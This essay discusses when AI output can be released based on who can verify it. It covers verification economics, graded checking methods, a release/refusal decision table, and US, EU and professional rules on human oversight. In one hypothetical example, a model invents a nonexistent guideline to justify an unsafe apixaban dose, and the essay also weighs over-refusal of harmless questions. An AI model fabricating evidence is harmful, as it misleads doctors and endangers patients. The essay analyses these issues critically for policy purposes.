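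Another answer is that adults may take risks with their own time and money. Someone who doesn't taste the stew can't fairly blame the developer if it's too salty. But a user can't accept a risk on behalf of someone else. The job applicant Daniel Hughes never agreed to let an employer rely on a chatbot's account of his past, and the running club's members didn't choose their treasurer's insecure website. Users also have less reason to check when the harm falls on other people, so developers can't count on them as much to do it.

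Developers can fairly argue that users are responsible for what they do with an answer if those users had good reason to doubt it and an easy way to check. The argument is less convincing when users had no way to check, because blaming them doesn't prevent the error.

### Why unchecked release can pay

A firm can profit from using AI on tasks that nobody can affordably check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain this with a model of two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is

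*w* × *t*/*S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long the truth takes to come out, and *S* is the expert's experience. A faulty program may fail within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show, and whoever approved it remains responsible throughout.

More experienced experts see problems sooner, but they also cost more. Suppose wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then earns eight times as much, so a check that takes them a quarter of the time costs twice as much.

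In the model, a firm automates a task if that costs less than paying a person. It can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than the most it is willing to spend. These two conditions give four zones, shown here with an example of each.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program with good tests |
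| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Advice on a company's long-term strategy |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Settling a long family feud |

The danger is in the Runaway Risk zone, because a firm there can save money now and leave others to deal with the mistakes later. In the model, the harm from unverified work is (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of AI work, *s* is the share that people can verify, and *τ* (tau) measures how closely the AI follows human intentions, from 0 to 1. For ordinary mistakes, 1 − *τ* acts much like an error rate.

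Suppose a firm produces 1,000 AI reports, half of them unverified, and *τ* is 0.9. The formula gives 50 harmful reports. If each does $1,000 of damage, spending $20,000 to check the unverified half is worthwhile because it prevents $50,000 of damage. But if the firm pays for only a fifth of the damage, skipping the check costs it $10,000 and saves it $20,000. The firm gains $10,000 and everyone else loses $40,000. This conflict is between a firm and the public, but Huang and colleagues described a similar one between a worker and an employer.

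Catalini and colleagues would make firms pay for more of the harm through liability or insurance. They mention that in February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent, after a certification process that included simulated attacks. An insurer has money at stake, so it has a reason to measure how often the agent fails. But insurance works better for financial losses than for injuries such as poisoning, which a payout can't undo.

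Catalini and colleagues' model is purely theoretical, and their working paper doesn't estimate from data how many tasks fall into each zone. They assume that only verified AI work adds to production, so in their model an AI that was always right but that nobody could verify would do no harm but produce nothing useful. That assumption rules out tools like the calculator, which people rely on without checking, so the model can't show that reliability is a poor substitute for checking. It does show why a firm's willingness to release an AI unchecked is little evidence that doing so is safe.

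A developer that refuses a task may also achieve little if a competitor will do it. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini doubts that limits on how firms use AI would survive competitive pressure, and he prefers investment in tools for monitoring AI output. Competitive pressure is a good reason to apply the same liability to every developer, but it doesn't oblige any developer to offer a dangerous service.

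### Matching the check to the property

Some properties of an AI's output can be checked mechanically, which can protect users who would never check for themselves. In *Grading the Graders*, Yajie Yin (2026) sorts such checks by where their standard of correctness comes from and what a pass guarantees. At the lowest level, the AI declares its own answer correct, which guarantees nothing. At a higher level, the check compares the answer with independent ground truth. At a still higher level, the check can show that the answer is complete, but only for properties that a program can settle within a defined area, and no check can do this for every property.

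In one of Yin's maths problems, the right answers were 0 and 2, but the AI gave only 2. Its answer passed a check that substituted 2 into the problem, because 2 does work. Solving the whole equation and comparing the answers revealed the missing 0. A lease summary that leaves out a clause has the same kind of error, but no program can solve a lease the way it solves an equation.

When a program can determine whether an output has the required property, Yin requires the stronger kind of check if errors would be serious, and otherwise recommends it only if it takes few resources. When a program can't, Yin considers simple checks enough for minor errors but calls for human review and a label stating the risk for serious ones.

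Yin also gives deployers a five-item checklist:

- State the property, and the range of cases in which a tool can settle it.
- Find out who set the standard, and escalate if it was the AI itself.
- Say whether a pass means that the answer is correct or also that it is complete.
- Decide what happens when a case falls outside the tool's range.
- Say who or what audits the checker.

The fourth item is especially useful, because users can easily assume that an output passed a check when they see no warning. For example, a program that compares the numbers in a translation with those in the original should report any page it couldn't read.

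A higher level doesn't mean greater accuracy. In Yin's test on 20 maths problems, an AI that worked in separately checked steps got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the AI alone got all 20 right every time. Most of the errors came from how the AI divided up the problems, so the checks often tested the wrong thing. Yin has tested the classification only with AI raters, whose ratings agreed moderately with Yin's own. The checklist also doesn't cover what to do if no human reviewer is available, whether the harm is reversible, or who suffers it.

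### One chatbot, many tasks

Developers can't release a general chatbot one task at a time, as they can a hospital translation tool or a hiring program, because people use the same text box to ask about salt, mushrooms and job applicants. Making release depend on the task therefore seems to require either banning the chatbot or allowing every use of it.

But the developer can still decide, for each kind of question, whether the chatbot should answer directly, show a source, ask for more information, send the user to an expert or decline. Catalini and colleagues similarly recommend that AI agents fall back on cautious behaviour when people can't verify the agents' actions.

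This approach requires the chatbot to recognise risky questions, and the chatbot will sometimes miss them. For example, a question about flavouring oil with garlic may seem to be only about taste. But a chatbot that treated every cooking question as a medical one would be tiresome, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Developers therefore need to measure both how often it misses dangerous questions and how often it refuses harmless ones.

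### A decision table

The outcomes in the table below depend on how feasible checking is, how serious an error would be, whether the harm can be reversed and who suffers it. The first row that fits a case gives its outcome.

| Who can check before the output is used? | Error cost | Is the harm reversible? | Who is harmed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone or no one | Low | Yes | Anyone | Open release |
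| The user, with a source or test | Moderate or high | Yes | The user | Release with sources or tests |
| The user, with a source or test | Moderate or high | Either | Others, or the user permanently | Release with sources or tests, with a check required first |
| An available expert | Moderate or high | Either | Anyone | Qualified review |
| Nobody in time, but audits show that errors are rare enough | Moderate or high | Either, with stricter limits if not | Anyone, with stricter limits for others | Release on measured reliability |
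| Nobody in time, and no such evidence | Moderate or high | Either | Anyone | Refusal |

Refusal means that the AI declines to make that particular claim, so it can still help with the rest of the request.

Qualified reviewers need enough time to review properly. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if an AI could check itself perfectly, it would still be unclear who is accountable, so high-stakes work needs a person who understands the output and accepts responsibility for it. But a reviewer who signs off in a hurry may take the blame without making anyone safer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because AI agents produce more code. Catalini and colleagues add that it may even shrink, because AI is taking over the junior work that teaches people to review.

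The next table applies these rules to one easy and one hard property from each of the four domains. An asterisk marks decisions that reasonable people could disagree about.

| Property | Who can check in time? | Error cost | Reversible? | Who is harmed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stew has the right amount of salt | The cook, by tasting | Low | Yes | The diners | Open release |
| A wild mushroom in a photo is safe to eat | Nobody, from the photo alone | Very high | Often not | Whoever eats it | Refusal* |
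| A budgeting program adds up correctly | The user, with sums they have worked out | Moderate | Usually | The user | Release with tests |
| A club's membership website is secure | A hired programmer | High | No | The members | Qualified review* |
| The prices in a translated menu match the original | The user, by comparing the numbers | Low | Yes | The user | Open release |
| Translated hospital instructions keep their meaning | Often nobody before the patient leaves | High | Not always | The patient | Measured reliability for Spanish, qualified review for Somali* |
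| A job applicant is on a public register of accountants | The employer, by looking it up | High | Often not | The applicant | Release with a source, after a required look-up |
| A former employer dismissed the applicant over missing cash | Usually nobody at the new firm | High | Often not | The applicant | Refusal |

Whether a chatbot should identify mushrooms depends partly on what foragers do when it refuses. A forager who gets no answer may turn to an app that gives no warnings, so someone could reasonably prefer a chatbot that names likely species and warns against eating them. In Quesma's test with free-form answers, models almost never mistook a poisonous mushroom for an edible one without adding a warning. But a forager may read the name and ignore the warning. Both sides can agree that the chatbot shouldn't call a mushroom safe to eat.

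People could disagree about what the club's treasurer would do without an AI-built website. A club that can't pay a programmer may keep its members' addresses in a spreadsheet and email it around, which isn't very secure either. In that case, an AI-built site that uses an established login service may be an improvement even without a review. The case for a review is stronger if the site will hold bank details, or if the club would otherwise use a membership service run by specialists.

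Whether to release the Spanish translations is a close decision because the machine matched the professionals section by section but may have done worse on complete instructions. A hospital where patients would otherwise go home with English instructions has good reason to use the machine. A hospital with a Spanish-speaking nurse on duty can ask the nurse to read the translation first.

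## Laws and policies that depend on whether a person can check

Some laws and professional rules require that a person be able to check an AI's output, for example by making software show a doctor the studies behind its advice. Others require a particular person to check it. Very few require evidence that the check catches errors. A hospital could have a bilingual reviewer check every machine translation and still not know whether that reviewer finds 90% of the errors or 10%.

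| Rule | Status | Must a check be possible? | Must someone make it? | Must anyone show that it catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for software that advises doctors | Law since 2016; guidance revised in January 2026 | Yes, or the software loses the exemption | No | Not routinely |
| US rule on machine translation in health care | In the federal regulations as of July 2026 | Assumed | Yes, a qualified translator | No |
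| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes, under Article 26 | No set standard |
| American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory, since July 2024 | Assumed | Yes, the lawyer | No, but a tested tool may need less checking |
| AI developers' usage policies | Terms of use | Assumed | Yes, for some uses | No |

### Software that advises doctors

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has four conditions:

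- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heartbeat trace.
- It works from medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", in the words of the U.S. Code, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

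Software that fails any of these conditions can still be allowed, but it remains a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The fourth condition resembles the argument for making release depend on checking, since software that doctors can't check needs another safeguard. The first condition has a different basis, since software that marks scans is a device even though a radiologist can easily check the marks.

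FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance on the exemption, isn't binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law. The full text, copied in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing from a patient's record. It also recommends putting the most useful details first so that doctors aren't overloaded.

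Two of the guidance's examples describe almost the same program. One ranks cancer drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies, and the other ranks depression treatments in the same way. The cancer program meets the fourth condition because it gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

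The FDA also doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its advice. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. Software that searches records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm, as the Epic Sepsis Model does, is a regulated device for the same reason. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". At a town hall in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours might still avoid regulation.

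The guidance gives automation bias as the reason for this limit and says the bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information. That is a good reason to exclude urgent decisions, but it doesn't show that unhurried doctors will check. The medical students in the prescribing experiments could open a drug reference with one click and often didn't. If the FDA doubts that doctors can review the software's advice, it may ask the developer for tests with users, but the official at the town hall said the agency had no specific recommendations for those tests.

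### Does a language model pass?

According to the same official, software built on a language model may meet the fourth condition if it gives doctors enough information to review the basis of its advice. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that language models fail this condition for three reasons. First, the real basis of a model's advice is a calculation that no doctor can usefully inspect, and the model's written explanation is more output rather than that basis. Second, its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. Third, a single confident recommendation hides the model's uncertainty.

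Xu illustrates the problem with an invented patient who needs the blood thinner apixaban. The patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7, which indicates weak kidneys. The drug's official label halves the usual dose of 5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of 1.5 or more. This patient meets all three. The model recommends the full dose and cites a guideline that doesn't exist, the doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

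If the software had instead shown the passage from the label beside the patient's three measurements, the doctor could have seen the mistake in seconds without knowing anything about the model's calculations. Xu's first reason therefore seems too strict, because a doctor needs evidence about the dose rather than access to the model's inner workings. The problem with citations is more serious, because a doctor who sees only the model's account of a guideline still has to find the guideline itself.

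Whether the exemption applies therefore depends more on the product than on the model. A developer can specify the sources for one task, such as choosing a dose of apixaban, but a chatbot that accepts any question will also get questions its designers never planned for. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) found that two popular models readily gave the kind of advice that would make them devices, even when told to follow the FDA's guidance. Those models are now old, but instructing the model is still a weak way to keep a product within the exemption.

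Software that advises patients gets no exemption, because the third condition covers only advice to professionals. But the FDA has cleared UpDoc, an app that uses a language model to talk patients through changes to their insulin doses under a plan set by their doctor. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. The developer can test that algorithm before release, so patients don't have to check its arithmetic, though the model could still misunderstand what a patient says.

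The FDA is considering broader rules for such products, and on 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited public comments (FDA, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a framework that rates each function by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Tools for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

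None of this is law yet. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper isn't even draft guidance and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments.

### Translations for patients

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive US federal money, which includes most hospitals. Its regulations allow machine translation, but under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) the translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Hospital discharge instructions would usually meet at least one of these conditions.

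The requirement was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in late July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the same rules that dealt with gender identity, but not the part on translation.

Whether the rule requires review depends on a text's content and importance, not on how often the machine is wrong. It covers Spanish translations as well as Somali ones, although the Seattle study found far fewer harmful errors in the Spanish. A US hospital therefore can't skip a required review of a Spanish translation, even if its own audits show that the machine does as well as professionals. It also can't ask just any nurse who speaks Spanish to do the review. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* explains that an employee's own claim to be proficient isn't enough.

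The requirement is this strict because machine translation of medical documents could cause "very serious misunderstandings", as the government warned when it introduced an earlier version, according to Slator's *US Endorses Post-Edited Machine Translation Obamacare Rules*. A rule based on error rates would also require every hospital to keep measuring those rates.

The timing of the review is less strict. The government letter that McDermott Will & Emery summarise says a qualified translator must review critical translations "as soon as practicable". That wording seems to allow a patient to receive the translation before it is reviewed, though a correction may then come too late.

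### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software for screening job applicants and assessing asylum claims. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

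These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as toys, that other EU safety laws cover.

An overseer who can override a system still needs to know when to do so. Suppose Daniel Hughes, the bookkeeper, applies for a job in Dublin, and screening software ranks him last because it has confused him with the director of a failed firm. The recruiter can move him up the list, but has no reason to if the software shows only the ranking. Making the recruiter aware of automation bias wouldn't reveal the mistake. To help Hughes, the developer would have to show which record lowered his rank and the date of birth on it.

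Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer adds little if they accept the first one's conclusion without checking it. Even for these systems, the Act sets no minimum share of false matches that the reviewers must catch.

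### Lawyers

American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 comes closest to matching the amount of checking to the task. The association published it in July 2024 to explain how existing professional duties apply to generative AI. It is advisory, since state authorities and courts make and enforce the binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and how the lawyer uses it. A tool that suggests ideas may need little checking, but a lawyer must review the legal analysis and citations in anything that goes to a court.

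The opinion also allows lawyers to use evidence of a tool's reliability in place of some checking. Suppose a lawyer needs summaries of 500 long contracts. The lawyer can read a smaller set in full, compare them with the AI's summaries and, if the summaries are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest. Reading whole contracts lets the lawyer find clauses that the summaries omit as well as those they misstate.

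The opinion doesn't say how large the sample should be. If the lawyer tests 20 contracts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean about 67 faulty summaries among the other 480. That risk might be acceptable for sorting contracts by subject, but not for finding every contract that lets a supplier terminate.

### Developers' own rules

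AI developers also require professional review for some uses of their models. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review the model's output before it goes out when a business uses the model to give consumers advice, or to help make decisions, in areas such as law, health care, insurance, finance and employment. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services for personalised advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review.

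These policies protect people unevenly. A tenant who gets advice on a lease through a company's app built on Anthropic's model should benefit from a lawyer's review, but one who pastes the same lease into the chatbot at home doesn't get that review. When OpenAI's policy attracted attention in late 2025, the company said ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed and that it would still help people understand legal and health information. That is reasonable for people who can't afford a lawyer, but they have to check the answers themselves.

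Developers also have limited ways to enforce the requirement. They can see what a business sends to the model, but they usually cannot see whether a professional read the answer or how long that person spent on it.

### Oversight that fails

The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He also argues that promising oversight can make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can say that a person makes the final decision. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is justified and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

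Oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its maker, at the expense of a person who had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had no direct way of seeing the valve's position.

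The doctor in Xu's apixaban example is in a similar position but has more control, because the real label was available. Xu writes that under current US law the doctor would bear the main liability for not checking the invented guideline. Xu proposes that the developer share liability when a model produces false evidence that a doctor couldn't realistically have detected, and that developers become more liable as their systems operate with less meaningful review.

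Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when overseers lack what they need. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on their own decisions, and the right intentions. Articles 14 and 26 are meant to secure some of these by law. Defenders can also point out that removing the overseer wouldn't improve the algorithm, and that someone wrongly refused a job or a benefit needs a person who can correct the mistake.

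This reply works well for medical translation. A qualified translator with both texts has the information and skill to find a wrong dose and can correct it before the patient sees it. The reply works less well for the recruiter in Dublin, who has the authority to change the ranking but lacks the facts needed to check it. Green's criticism is therefore stronger against Article 14 than against the translation rule. Even a qualified translator, though, may hurry through the fiftieth page of the day.

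An organisation can test whether its overseers catch errors, which its existing figures may not show. In another of Xu's invented cases, clinicians have accepted 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" ratings of patients over a year. Xu treats this as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the ratings, but careful clinicians would also have accepted 99% if the chatbot was right 99% of the time. The clinic could find out which is true by adding 50 invented patients with wrong ratings to the queue and counting how many the clinicians catch. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into scans of harmless bags.
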